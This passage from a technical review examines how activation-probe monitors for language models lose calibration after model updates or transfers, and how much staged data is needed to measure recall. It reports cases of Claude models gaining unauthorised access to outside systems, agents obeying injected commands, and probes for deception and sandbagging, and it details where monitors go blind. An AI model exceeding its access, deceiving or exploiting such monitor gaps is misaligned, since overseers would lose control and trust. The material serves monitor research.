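| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, both chat models | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio is 17.4 rather than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) Recall also rose in every test where false alarms doubled, so those updates led to more false alarms but not more missed attacks.

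The last row is the dangerous one because a developer could easily mistake it for an improvement. The probe lost half its recall, but its false alarms fell by about 95%. This happened in only one test, which isn't enough to tell how common it is.

A uniform shift in scores can produce this pattern. If benign scores follow a normal curve, an update that raised every score by 1.3 standard deviations would increase the false-positive rate from 1% to about 15%. Harmful prompts would still outscore benign ones as often as before, so AUROC would stay the same.

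Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim looked at 120 combinations of update, dataset and layer where the false-positive rate had changed noticeably. When they accounted only for a shift in the scores, they could reproduce the change in that rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 27% of the combinations. Accounting for the change in spread as well raised this to 86%.

Eight of the ten large rises came from the first nine tests, which mostly compared a base model with its chat version. The other nine, which mostly compared successive chat models or successive stages of their training, produced the other two rises and the one fall. The two sets of tests also gave the models their prompts in different formats, and Shire and Kim decline to attribute the difference in results to the kind of update.

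They also fine-tuned one base model themselves, and safety training changed the false-positive rate far more than general training did. The rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target after 25 steps on a safety dataset, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on ordinary instructions. They suggest that safety training pushes benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, but they have not demonstrated this.

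An overall rate can hide a change for one kind of prompt. After the Phi update, the probe's false-positive rate was 1.2 times as high as before on general benign prompts, but 2.2 times as high on XSTest's harmless prompts with alarming words. On the distilled models that Tsatsos tested, 38–68% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts were flagged at the default threshold, compared with 29–42% on the base models.

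### Resetting the threshold

Fixing the false-positive rate takes little work and no new labels. Developers run their stored benign prompts through the new model and apply the quantile rule to the new scores. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Shire and Kim point out that the benign prompts must come from the same population as the ones that set the original threshold, and that developers must have kept the prompts themselves, because the old scores can't be reused.

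The same stored prompts also show whether the threshold needs to be reset. Comparing how many of them crossed the old threshold before and after the update identified 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11% of the other cases. A check based on AUROC identified 2% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved.

Recall after a reset depends on how well the old probe works on the new model at that false-positive rate. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false alarms, recall after the reset was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update. On the other dataset for the same update, it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the remaining seven tests, recall stayed close to its old level or improved. These nine tests do not include the Mistral update that halved recall.

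Neither the reset nor the count of crossings would reveal an update that lowered only the scores of dangerous prompts. Detecting such a change requires labelled dangerous prompts, and it works only for the kinds of danger those prompts represent.

### Three ways to translate activations

When the new model is a different one altogether, using the old probe requires a map between the two models' activations. To build one, developers run a set of texts, called anchors, through both models. Let **a**ᵢ be the old model's activations for anchor *i* and **b**ᵢ the new model's, each centred by subtracting that model's average over all anchors. A representation map is a matrix that approximately turns each **a**ᵢ into **b**ᵢ, or the reverse.

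Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. For two models with equally many activations, it chooses the matrix R that minimises

Σᵢ ‖R**a**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ‖², subject to R'R = I

The condition R'R = I means that R cannot stretch or shrink vectors. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of the matrix C = Σᵢ **b**ᵢ**a**ᵢ', which writes C as UΣV', where V' rotates, Σ stretches and U rotates again. Leaving out the stretch gives R = UV'. An old probe with weights **w** becomes a new one with weights R**w**, so running it on the new model takes no more compute than running an ordinary probe.

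Ridge regression allows any matrix W, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. It minimises

Σᵢ ‖W**a**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ‖² + λ × (the sum of the squared entries of W)

where the penalty λ discourages large entries. Take the simplest case, a single activation that is identical in the two models, so that the correct translation is to multiply by 1. If the squares of the anchors' activations add up to s, ridge multiplies by s/(s + λ) instead. With λ = 1, an activation that varies a lot among the anchors (s = 100) keeps 99% of its size, while one that hardly varies (s = 0.01) keeps only 1%. Procrustes keeps both at full size.

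Relative representations avoid fitting a map. They replace an input's activations with a list of its distances to the anchors. Bakker and Louizos use the angle between the input's activations **x** and each anchor's activations **a**ᵢ, which here are not centred:

distanceᵢ = arccos( **x** · **a**ᵢ / (‖**x**‖ ‖**a**ᵢ‖) )

With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whichever model processed it. Developers train a probe on the old model's angles and apply it to the new model's. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one list before measuring the angles, so nobody has to match layers between the two models.

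The choice of anchors determines how much dangerous material the translation is fitted on. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, fitted both Procrustes and ridge maps on 600 neutral sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Shire and Kim fitted these two maps on stored benign prompts when they tried them as a repair. Bakker and Louizos instead took their anchors from the task's training prompts, and for their safety tests they had deliberately chosen prompts that often led to unsafe answers. Their results therefore do not show how well benign anchors work alone.

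Maps fitted only on benign inputs can carry some safety-related information between models, even very different ones. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in a language model that leads from unsafe prompts to safe ones, and translated it for image generators using maps fitted only on benign text. Adding the translated direction to a generator's activations reduced unsafe images about as well as a direction learned on the generator itself from unsafe examples. But steering only needs a direction that is roughly right on average, while a monitor has to put each input on the correct side of a threshold.

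### What 600 anchors leave out

Centring makes the 600 lists of anchor activations add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the other 599. They therefore cover at most 599 independent directions, and a map fitted on them has a rank of at most 599. In a model with 4,096 activations, the map sends at least 3,497 independent directions to zero.

If a dangerous input differed from a benign one only in those directions, the two would have the same translated activations and the same score, so no threshold could separate them. Ridge has the same limit. In a relative representation, the part of an activation at right angles to all the anchors affects the angles only through its length, so the probe can't distinguish two such parts of equal length.

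A map fitted on 600 anchors would keep only about 15% (599/4,096) of the squared length of a random direction. Safety-related directions are not random, and ordinary text evidently covers much of them. Alpman and Altun estimate that the anchors' limited span reduced the alignment between their most transferable probes and the new model's own probes by 10.5% to 30.4%, depending on the task.

They had expected this loss to explain why some probes transferred worse than others. Logistic regression probes did worse than simpler ones, and they thought this was because these probes put more of their weight outside the main directions covered by the anchors. But across four core tasks, the share of a probe's weight inside those directions had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well it transferred. Removing the weight outside them before the transfer raised AUROC by 0.066 on one task but lowered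 it by 0.091 and 0.121 on two others.

Using 20,000 anchors removed the limit of 599 directions, but the average AUROC of the Procrustes-translated probes over the four tasks rose only from 0.882 to 0.891. This also shows that the lost directions mattered little on these benchmarks, where the test prompts were similar in kind to the prompts used to train the probes. They could matter more for an attack that shows up mainly in directions that ordinary text never uses, but these tests include no such attacks by design.

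The variety of the anchors mattered more than their number. When Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 SQuAD sentences with 600 texts drawn from prose, code, dialogue and languages other than English, AUROC on an unfamiliar set of prompt injections rose from 0.781 to 0.887, which was higher than with 5,000 SQuAD sentences.

### Better fit, worse transfer

Alpman and Altun tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. Their best probes were "mean-shift" probes, which use the difference between the average activations of the two classes as their weights. On tasks where the label depends only on the input, such as whether a request is harmful or a maths problem is hard, these probes reached 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC (AUROC minus 0.5) of mean-shift probes trained directly on the new model, after a Procrustes translation. On XSTest, for example, the translated probes had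 an AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.976 for the new model's own probes.

Recall fell somewhat more. With the threshold set on other harmless XSTest prompts for a 5% false-positive rate, the translated mean-shift probes caught 81.1% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 86.0% for the new models' own probes. The translated logistic probes still had an AUROC of around 0.9 but caught only 50.7%, compared with 80.5% for the new models' own logistic probes. Logistic regression gives weight to directions in which the old model's activations vary little, and those directions correspond least well between models.

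When Alpman and Altun set the translated probes' threshold on benign prompts from another dataset, the probes flagged 31% of XSTest's harmless prompts instead of the intended 5%. Probes trained on the new model flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the calibration set rather than the translation.

For anyone who relies on ordinary text, the most important result is that the maps that matched held-out anchors more closely gave worse probes. Alpman and Altun compared Procrustes with five more flexible methods, including ridge and small neural networks. On held-out anchors, the average cosine between translated and actual activations was 0.66 to 0.71 for the five flexible methods and 0.60 for Procrustes (1 would mean a perfect match in direction). But the flexible methods' probes had an average AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 over the four tasks, compared with 0.88 for Procrustes. With 20,000 anchors,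 the flexible maps still fitted better and transferred worse.

The covariance-ratio argument explains this result from a real system. A quarter of the directions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in the SQuAD text, but the other three quarters held 39.6% of the squared weight of the maths-difficulty probes and 19.6% for a truthfulness task. A map can do badly in those three quarters with almost no increase in its error on SQuAD. Ridge shrank the least-used quarter of directions 7.1 times as strongly as the most-used quarter, much as in the example with s = 0.01. A developer who picked the map with the lowest error on ordinary text would have picked a worse one for monitoring.

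Procrustes also beat relative representations in Alpman and Altun's tests. On XSTest, at a 5% false-positive rate, mean-shift probes caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts with Procrustes and 40.6% with Bakker and Louizos's all-layer method. Bakker and Louizos report that their transferred probes kept at least 85% of above-chance AUROC on average, but they tested different models and tasks, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

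Translation can also repair a probe after a smaller update. Duan fitted maps between the old and updated activations of the same unlabelled prompts, and these maps repaired all 111 stale probes in a separate test. A probe had to regain only half of its lost AUROC to count as repaired, but most regained nearly all of it. Probes for harmful requests, for instance, reached between 0.954 and 0.958 after repair, compared with 0.951 originally.

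Restoring a monitor's AUROC does not make its old threshold reliable. When Shire and Kim applied ridge maps and kept the old threshold, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, including nine of their own fine-tuned models. With Procrustes, it did so in 13 of the 27. Developers who translate activations still have to check the threshold and probably reset it.

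### When the label depends on the model

Monitors for what a request asks for, such as a weapon, transfer better between models than monitors for whether the model will flatter the user, deceive them or produce something unsafe. That behaviour depends on the model, whereas the content of a request is the same whichever model receives it.

Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, defined as a model changing its answer to match the user's stated opinion. The AUROC of mean-shift probes fell from 0.78 on their own model to 0.71 after translation, and that of logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. When the user argued against the model's own leaning, one model often gave in where another did not, and this difference accounted for nearly all of the mean-shift probes' loss. No translation map can fix this, because the translated probe predicts the old model's behavior.

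Bakker and Louizos also found uneven results when they trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was unsafe. On the BeaverTails prompts, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 when transferred to other models in the original group. On newer models outside that group, the same probes had an AUROC of 0.792 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.630 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B. These last three figures are imprecise because the newer models gave unsafe answers to only 1% to 5% of the prompts.

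Transfer failed more clearly for probes that predict whether a solution to a maths problem will be correct. Transferred to GPT-OSS, they had an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing, while probes trained on GPT-OSS reached about 0.785. The new model therefore contained information about correctness that the transferred probes did not detect. The same method had moved trivia probes to GPT-OSS with an AUROC of 0.944, so success on one task did not guarantee success on another.

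Only labelled examples from the new model revealed these failures, and a developer who has such examples may not need a transferred probe. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a probe trained from scratch on the new model did better than a translated one when trained on more than about 4 labelled examples for XSTest, 19 for another set of harmful requests and 57 for maths difficulty. They recommend translation mainly when the original labelled texts no longer exist or the developer isn't allowed to use them.

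## Reweighting ordinary data to stand in for dangerous data

Developers who lack labelled dangerous inputs usually have millions of ordinary ones. Importance weighting is a standard statistical method that uses a sample from one population of inputs to estimate a model's error on another, by weighting some examples more than others. To estimate a monitor's error on dangerous inputs, it would give extra weight to the few ordinary inputs that most resemble them.

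### Why weighting gives the right average

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) its probability in the target, the population that developers care about. The weight for x is the density ratio, r(x) = q(x)/p(x). (The earlier density-ratio bound used only the largest ratio.) If L(x) is the monitor's loss on x, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, then

average of r(x)L(x) over ordinary inputs = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · L(x) = Σ q(x)L(x)

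which is the average loss on the target. The weighted average over a random sample of ordinary inputs is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target loss, meaning that it is right on average over many samples. Developers can also train a monitor to minimise the weighted loss.

Suppose 90% of harmless prompts are short and 10% are long, and a monitor flags 0.5% of the short ones and 5.5% of the long ones, or 1% overall. In a new product, half the prompts will be long. Long prompts get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and short ones get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted false-positive rate is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5 × 5.5% = 3%, which is the rate to expect in the new product.

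*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions for reweighting. As with the density-ratio bound, every input that can occur in the target population must also be possible in ordinary traffic. The labelling rule must be the same in both populations. "Delete the old backups" would break that condition if it is harmless in a chat window but dangerous when the model can reach a company's servers. Developers must also know r(x), at least up to a constant factor.

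Reweighting changes how much each example counts but not its label. A million benign examples contain no attacks, so no choice of weights can estimate recall from them. Reweighting can help with recall only if the logs already contain some labelled dangerous inputs.

### Ten examples out of a million

Suppose we have a million logged inputs, all correctly labelled, and a target distribution that puts half its probability on a region containing 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs, perhaps questions about one type of industrial controller. The other half of the target looks like ordinary traffic. About ten logged inputs fall in the region, and each gets a weight of 0.5/0.00001 = 50,000. The other 999,990 get about 0.5 each.

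The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to about a million, and the ten examples contribute half of that total. Their squares add up to about 25 billion, nearly all of it from the same ten examples. The effective sample size is therefore about 10¹² / (2.5 × 10¹⁰) = 40.

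Each mistake on one of the ten raises the estimated error by 5 percentage points. If the monitor gets 20% of the region's inputs wrong, the region adds 10 points to the true error on the target. But about one log in seven would, by chance, contain no mistakes from the region, and the estimate from that log would omit those 10 points. Checks of a monitor's probabilities have the same problem. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that a few heavily weighted examples can greatly inflate a weighted measure of calibration error.

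The estimate is worse, but looks more reliable, when the log contains no inputs from the region. If the region held only 1 in 10 million ordinary inputs, a log of a million would miss it about 90% of the time. Every logged input would then have the same weight, so the effective sample size would be one million, the highest possible. After the usual step of dividing by the sum of the weights, the estimate would be the error rate on the rest of the traffic.

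The average weight can show whether part of the target distribution is missing from the log. True weights average 1 over ordinary traffic when nothing is missing, so an average of 0.5 would mean that half the target is missing. Developers can't use this check if they know the weights only up to a constant factor.

### The second-moment condition

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on the one sample that developers have. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) shows that the estimate's precision depends on the second moment of the weights, E[r²], which is the average squared weight over ordinary inputs. The paper also proves that weighted learning can succeed with unbounded weights if E[r²] is finite. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves that for a large sample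 of n inputs, the effective sample size approaches n/E[r²]. In the example, E[r²] is about 25,000, so the effective sample size is again about 40.

A finite second moment can still be too large to be useful. For a single monitor chosen in advance, with weights no larger than M, Cortes and colleagues' bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

target error ≤ weighted error + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2E[r²] ln(1/δ)/n)

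With δ at 5%, the two extra terms in the example are 0.10 and 0.39. If a monitor made no mistakes on the million logged inputs, its error on the target would be guaranteed only to be below 49%. With 100 million labelled inputs, that limit would fall to about 4%.

Cortes and colleagues also give cases where the condition fails. If both populations are normally distributed, E[r²] is infinite unless the ordinary inputs are spread at least about 71% as widely as the target. They trained weighted classifiers on simulated data on either side of that limit. When the ordinary spread was 75% of the target's, the error fell fairly quickly as the sample grew. When the spread was 30%, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples, because a few extreme points received almost all the weight.

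If the spreads are equal and the averages differ by k standard deviations, E[r²] is e^(k²). A million inputs then give an effective sample size of about 368,000 for a shift of one standard deviation, 18,000 for two and 123 for three. Small shifts in many activations add up. If 100 independent activations each shift by 0.3 standard deviations, the combined shift is √100 × 0.3 = 3 standard deviations.

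Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features can never raise the effective sample size in the large-sample limit, and they recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. That advice is risky for a monitor. Dropping the one activation that separates an attack from a harmless request would make the weights more even. But inputs that match on the remaining activations would then be mostly harmless in ordinary traffic and mostly dangerous in the target data, so the labelling rule would differ between the two.

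### Estimating the ratio takes the missing inputs

Nobody can write down p(x) and q(x) for text, so developers have to estimate their ratio. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a common way to do this, which is to train a classifier to tell ordinary inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives input x a probability c(x) of being a target input, the weight on x is proportional to c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

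The target inputs need no labels, which is a real advantage when the target is, say, next month's customers. That advantage disappears for dangerous inputs, since finding them amounts to labelling them. Attacks written by testers can stand in for them, but the weights will then describe the testers' attacks. (Importance sampling, a related method in which the tester chooses which inputs to draw, needs a different kind of knowledge.)

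The classifier also works poorly where the populations barely overlap. Some of Tibshirani and colleagues' classifiers occasionally gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they kept the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. With those limits, the largest weight can be at most 9,801 times the smallest, but the industrial controller example requires a factor of 100,000.

### Weighted thresholds

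The quantile rule for setting a threshold counts every calibration score equally. Tibshirani and colleagues' version, weighted conformal prediction, counts them by weight. For a new input x, calibration example i gets the share

r(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ r(xⱼ) + r(x))

and the new input's own share, r(x) divided by the same total, goes to an imaginary score of infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares, added up from the bottom, reach 1 − α. If the calibration examples are benign and the weights are correct, a benign input from the target triggers a false alarm with probability at most α. Equal weights give back the ordinary quantile rule.

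The paper's test used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. The method's ranges were supposed to contain the true noise level 90% of the time. After the researchers shifted two of the five input variables, the unweighted ranges contained it only 82.2% of the time. True weights raised this to 90.8%, and estimated weights raised it to 91.0%. The weighted results varied more across random splits of the data, entirely because the effective sample size was smaller.

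This was a favourable case, with only five variables and a shift that followed a simple formula. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the method needs the ratio to be known exactly or approximated well, even when the inputs have many dimensions, and a probe may read thousands of activations.

The rule can also prevent a monitor from ever raising an alarm in the rare region. Suppose the million logged inputs are all benign, and the target is the benign traffic of a new product, half of it in the rare region. A new input from the region has a share of 50,000/1,050,000, or 4.8%, and the rule assigns all of that share to an infinite score. The finite scores have the remaining 95.2%, which is less than the 99% required when α is 1%, so the threshold for that input is infinite. The monitor would miss every attack in the region, and the false-alarm guarantee would still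 hold.

### Learned weights and clipping

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) analyses what happens when developers learn the weights from samples that miss a small region. In a version of the paper's example, the region holds 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs, and the target is 90% ordinary traffic and 10% inputs from the region, so the true weight there is about 10,000. With 10,000 inputs from each population, the ordinary sample contains nothing from the region about 90% of the time, while the target sample contains about a thousand inputs from it.

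Wang and Goel prove that least-squares fitting, a popular way to learn weights, then gives the region the largest weight allowed. If the weights must average 1, the region's weight is 100,000, which is ten times too high, and every other input gets a weight of zero. The fitted weights therefore place the whole target in the region, where the calibration set has no examples.

Even with exact weights, the threshold can be badly wrong. A calibration set of 1,000 ordinary inputs has about a 1% chance of including one from the region, and that input would then carry more than 90% of the total weight and almost entirely determine the threshold. In Wang and Goel's construction, inputs from the region have the lowest scores, so about 90% of the target's inputs would exceed a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms. The conformal guarantee still holds because it is an average over calibration sets,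 most of which contain no input from the region.

Their remedy is to clip the weights, by allowing none above a limit B while fitting them. Clipping discards part of the target:

share lost = average over ordinary inputs of the amount by which r(x) exceeds B

True weights average 1, so the share lost equals 1 minus the average clipped weight. Developers can estimate this share from ordinary inputs once they have learned the clipped weights well. They then make the false-alarm target stricter by that share plus a small margin. If the family of weights they chose can represent the true ones, this restores the guarantee, and the amount of data required depends on B instead of E[r²].

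Clipping works well when the very large weights cover little of the target distribution. Wang and Goel give the example of an input x spread evenly between 0 and 1, with weights r(x) = 1/(2√x). These weights have no upper limit and an infinite second moment, but clipping them at B loses only 1/(4B) of the target distribution. With B at 100, the loss is 0.25%, so developers would aim for a false-alarm rate of about 0.75% instead of 1%.

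Capping the weights achieves almost nothing in the industrial-controller example. A limit of 1,000 would lose 49% of the target distribution. Subtracting that from an allowed false-alarm rate of 1% leaves a negative number, which only a monitor that never raises an alarm can satisfy. Keeping the loss below 1% would require a limit above 49,000, close to the true weight of 50,000. Cortes and colleagues had reached a similar view of capping weights in training. In their simulation, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then performance got worse. They expected capping to help less when the large weights are real than when they come from estimation error.

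Wang and Goel's experiments show a benefit for moderate shifts. They used photographs from wildlife cameras, with new camera locations as the target, and aimed for sets of possible species that contained the right one 80% of the time. Over 30 trials, clipped and unclipped weights both came close to 80% on average, and clipping gave more consistent results. However, clipping at limits of 40 and 80 gave results well below 80%. In another test, on crime rates in US communities, most methods fell far short when the target was communities with larger Black populations. Wang and Goel suggest that the weights they allowed could not describe that shift. All of these experiments used unlabelled samples from the target to learn the weights.

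### Do weights survive training?

Weighting can also lose its effect when developers use it to train a classifier. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the classifiers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. Classifiers trained with different class weights agreed with one another about as often as classifiers trained with the same class weights from different random starting points.

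A model with one activation shows how training can undo the effect of weighting. Suppose a benign example sits at x = 0 and a dangerous one at x = 1, and the score before the sigmoid is k(x − t), so that t is the boundary. A weight of 256 on the dangerous example should move the boundary towards the benign one. When k is 10, the weighted loss is lowest at t = 0.22. But any boundary between the two points separates them, so training can keep lowering the loss by raising k. At k = 100 the best boundary is 0.47, and as k grows it approaches 0.5, where it would be without weights.

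The effect of weighting fades only if the classifier can fit its training data perfectly, but a probe that reads thousands of activations often can. Byrd and Lipton saw the effect fade in plain logistic regression too. Penalising large parameters in the classifier preserved some of the effect, as did stopping training early. Removing examples of one class from the training set, instead of giving them less weight, also changed the classifier's predictions. The effect faded slowly when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but the most extreme weightings took more than 100 passes to settle.

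Later work narrowed the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained it mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports results suggesting that weights can still affect performance on the target when training stops after a finite number of steps.

Gogolashvili and colleagues find that whether reweighting helps depends mainly on whether the model can represent the correct rule. A model that can will approach that rule without weights, given enough data and enough overlap between the populations. Otherwise, the model must make mistakes somewhere, and the weights determine where. They prove this for kernel ridge regression, which includes linear models and some approximations to very wide neural networks. A linear probe probably can't represent the correct rule for harm exactly, so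 weighting could improve it if a penalty or early stopping keeps the weights' effect from fading during training.

None of this affects weights in an error estimate or a threshold, because developers apply those to the scores of a finished monitor.

### Shifts that weighting can handle

Liu and Ziebart (2017) observe in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* that weighting tends to work when the two populations are fairly similar and data is plentiful. Many changes in ordinary traffic, such as a new mix of languages, products or prompt lengths, meet both conditions.

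For these changes, developers may not need to estimate a ratio over thousands of activations. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if only the mix of a simple variable's categories changes, and the inputs within each category stay the same, the ratio for an input is the ratio for its category. In the example with short and long prompts, the only numbers needed were the two shares of long prompts, 10% and 50%. A thousand benign prompts, 100 of them long, would have an effective sample size of 360 after weighting, which is enough to set a threshold with a 1% false-alarm target.

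The assumption about categories can fail. If long prompts were mostly code in the old product and are mostly legal contracts in the new one, weighting by length will not correct the false-positive rate. Once the new product has users, calibrating on its own benign traffic is simpler and more reliable. Weighting is most useful before launch, or when developers have labels only for the old traffic.

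Developers can reweight labelled attacks in the same way. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42.5% of automated red-teaming prompts. If a tenth of real attacks resembled the red-teaming prompts and the rest resembled the short attacks, the probe would miss about 12% of them. If half did, it would miss about 26%. These figures depend on a guess about what attackers will do, and they exclude any kind of attack missing from the test set.

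## Measuring recall on staged dangerous examples

Developers need dangerous examples to measure recall, and weighting cannot supply attacks that are missing from the data. Real examples are scarce. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

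Even that count depends on the recall of a search. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. In the larger search, Claude read only the 9.2 million transcripts that a first stage selected.

Because real dangerous inputs are rare, testers write attacks themselves, have language models generate them, or put a model in a situation that provokes bad behaviour. Recall measured on these staged examples is uncertain because there may be too few of them and because they may differ from real ones. Collecting more examples of the same kind reduces only the first source of uncertainty.

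### 299 examples without a miss

Suppose a monitor misses a fraction m of some population of dangerous inputs, and testers draw n inputs from it independently. The chance that the monitor catches all n is (1 − m)ⁿ. If it does catch them all, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of m that makes this chance 5%, because any higher miss rate would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

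m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation comes from taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small, so nm ≈ 3.

To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99%, testers need a monitor to catch all of at least 299 staged examples, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. A 1% false-alarm target requires the same number of examples. If a monitor had caught all four of Anthropic's incidents, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would still be 53%.

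A good monitor can easily fail this test. One with a true recall of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 examples without a miss. Testers can allow for some misses by using more examples: 473 with one miss, or 628 with two, also support a recall of 99%. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, use the general form of the calculation. For K errors in n examples and a maximum acceptable error rate α, it adds up the binomial probabilities of 0 to K errors at a true rate of α:

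p = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ C(n, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If p is small enough, the true rate is probably below α. With no errors, p is just (1 − α)ⁿ.

The calculation assumes that nobody used the same examples to choose the threshold. Developers who try many thresholds and keep one that happens to look good will overstate its performance. Messoudi and Mansar test thresholds in an order fixed beforehand and stop at the first failure. This method exceeded the error limit in 7.8% of their tests, compared with about half for simpler methods.

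They limit the false omission rate, which is the share of allowed inputs that are actually dangerous. This suits their datasets, where roughly half of the inputs were dangerous. In ordinary traffic, dangerous inputs are so rare that this share is tiny regardless of the monitor's recall.

Showing that recall is poor takes far fewer examples. Gao's probe detected none of 38 cases in which an agent obeyed an injected command. If the cases were independent, the same formula, applied to detections instead of misses, puts the probe's recall below 8%.

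### Thirty paraphrases of ten scenarios

Testers can quickly produce 300 attack prompts by writing ten scenarios and asking a language model for 30 paraphrases of each, but the paraphrases are unlikely to be independent tests. A monitor that recognises one request for a nerve agent will probably recognise most rewordings of it. If the monitor catches all 300 prompts, the formula gives an upper limit of 1% on its miss rate only when the prompts are treated as independent. In the extreme case, where the monitor catches either all the versions of a scenario or none, the testers have run only ten independent tests, and the upper limit is 26%.

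Intermediate cases depend on ρ, the correlation between the results for two versions of the same scenario. A standard approximation divides the number of examples by 1 + (v − 1)ρ, where v is the number of versions of each scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 prompts provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no misses, because every result is the same, so it is safer to count scenarios. A new scenario then adds more evidence than another paraphrase, though paraphrases can still reveal that a monitor depends on particular words.

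Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, measured how repeated scenarios affect the scores of classifiers that predict whether an AI agent will obey planted commands. The agent did office tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants commands in the emails and documents an agent reads. Sinha trained and tested the classifiers on 240 cases where the agent had read a planted command. When versions of the same user task could appear in both the training and test data, a probe had an AUROC of 0.853 and a simple classifier of the visible text had 0.793. When each task was confined to one side of the split, the probe averaged 0.795 and the text classifier fell to 0.673.

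Sinha also recalculated the probe's 95% interval by resampling whole tasks instead of individual cases, which widened it from 0.799–0.897 to 0.767–0.920. Since an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the wider interval is roughly what 100 independent cases would give.

Anthropic's four incidents have a similar problem. They all happened in evaluations built by the same partner, which told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access even though a configuration error had connected it.

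### Honest and deceptive training pairs

Even 299 independent examples establish recall only for the population they came from. This limit matters for deception by the model, because researchers have many ways to stage deception but very few confirmed real cases.

Much of the recent work starts from *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the earlier paper makes its training pairs. Researchers give the model two copies of a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, as if the model had written it. One copy follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other follows an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction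 the model received.

Both copies contain the same statement, so the probe cannot distinguish them by the statement's wording. The researchers also leave out the activations for the last five tokens, so the probe's input ends at about "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false. They want the probe to detect an intention to deceive rather than a false sentence.

That training worked surprisingly well on more elaborate deception. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios where a model hid insider trading or sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did badly on a test. But the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

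The training label records what the instruction was, which may not match what the model does. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the rate at which the two agree, when both instructions are equally common, as

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is how often the model lies under that instruction. If it lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 70% when told to deceive, 17.5% of the labels are wrong as labels for lying. A perfectly obedient model makes every label right, but then the data cannot show whether the probe has learned to detect lying or only the instruction to lie.

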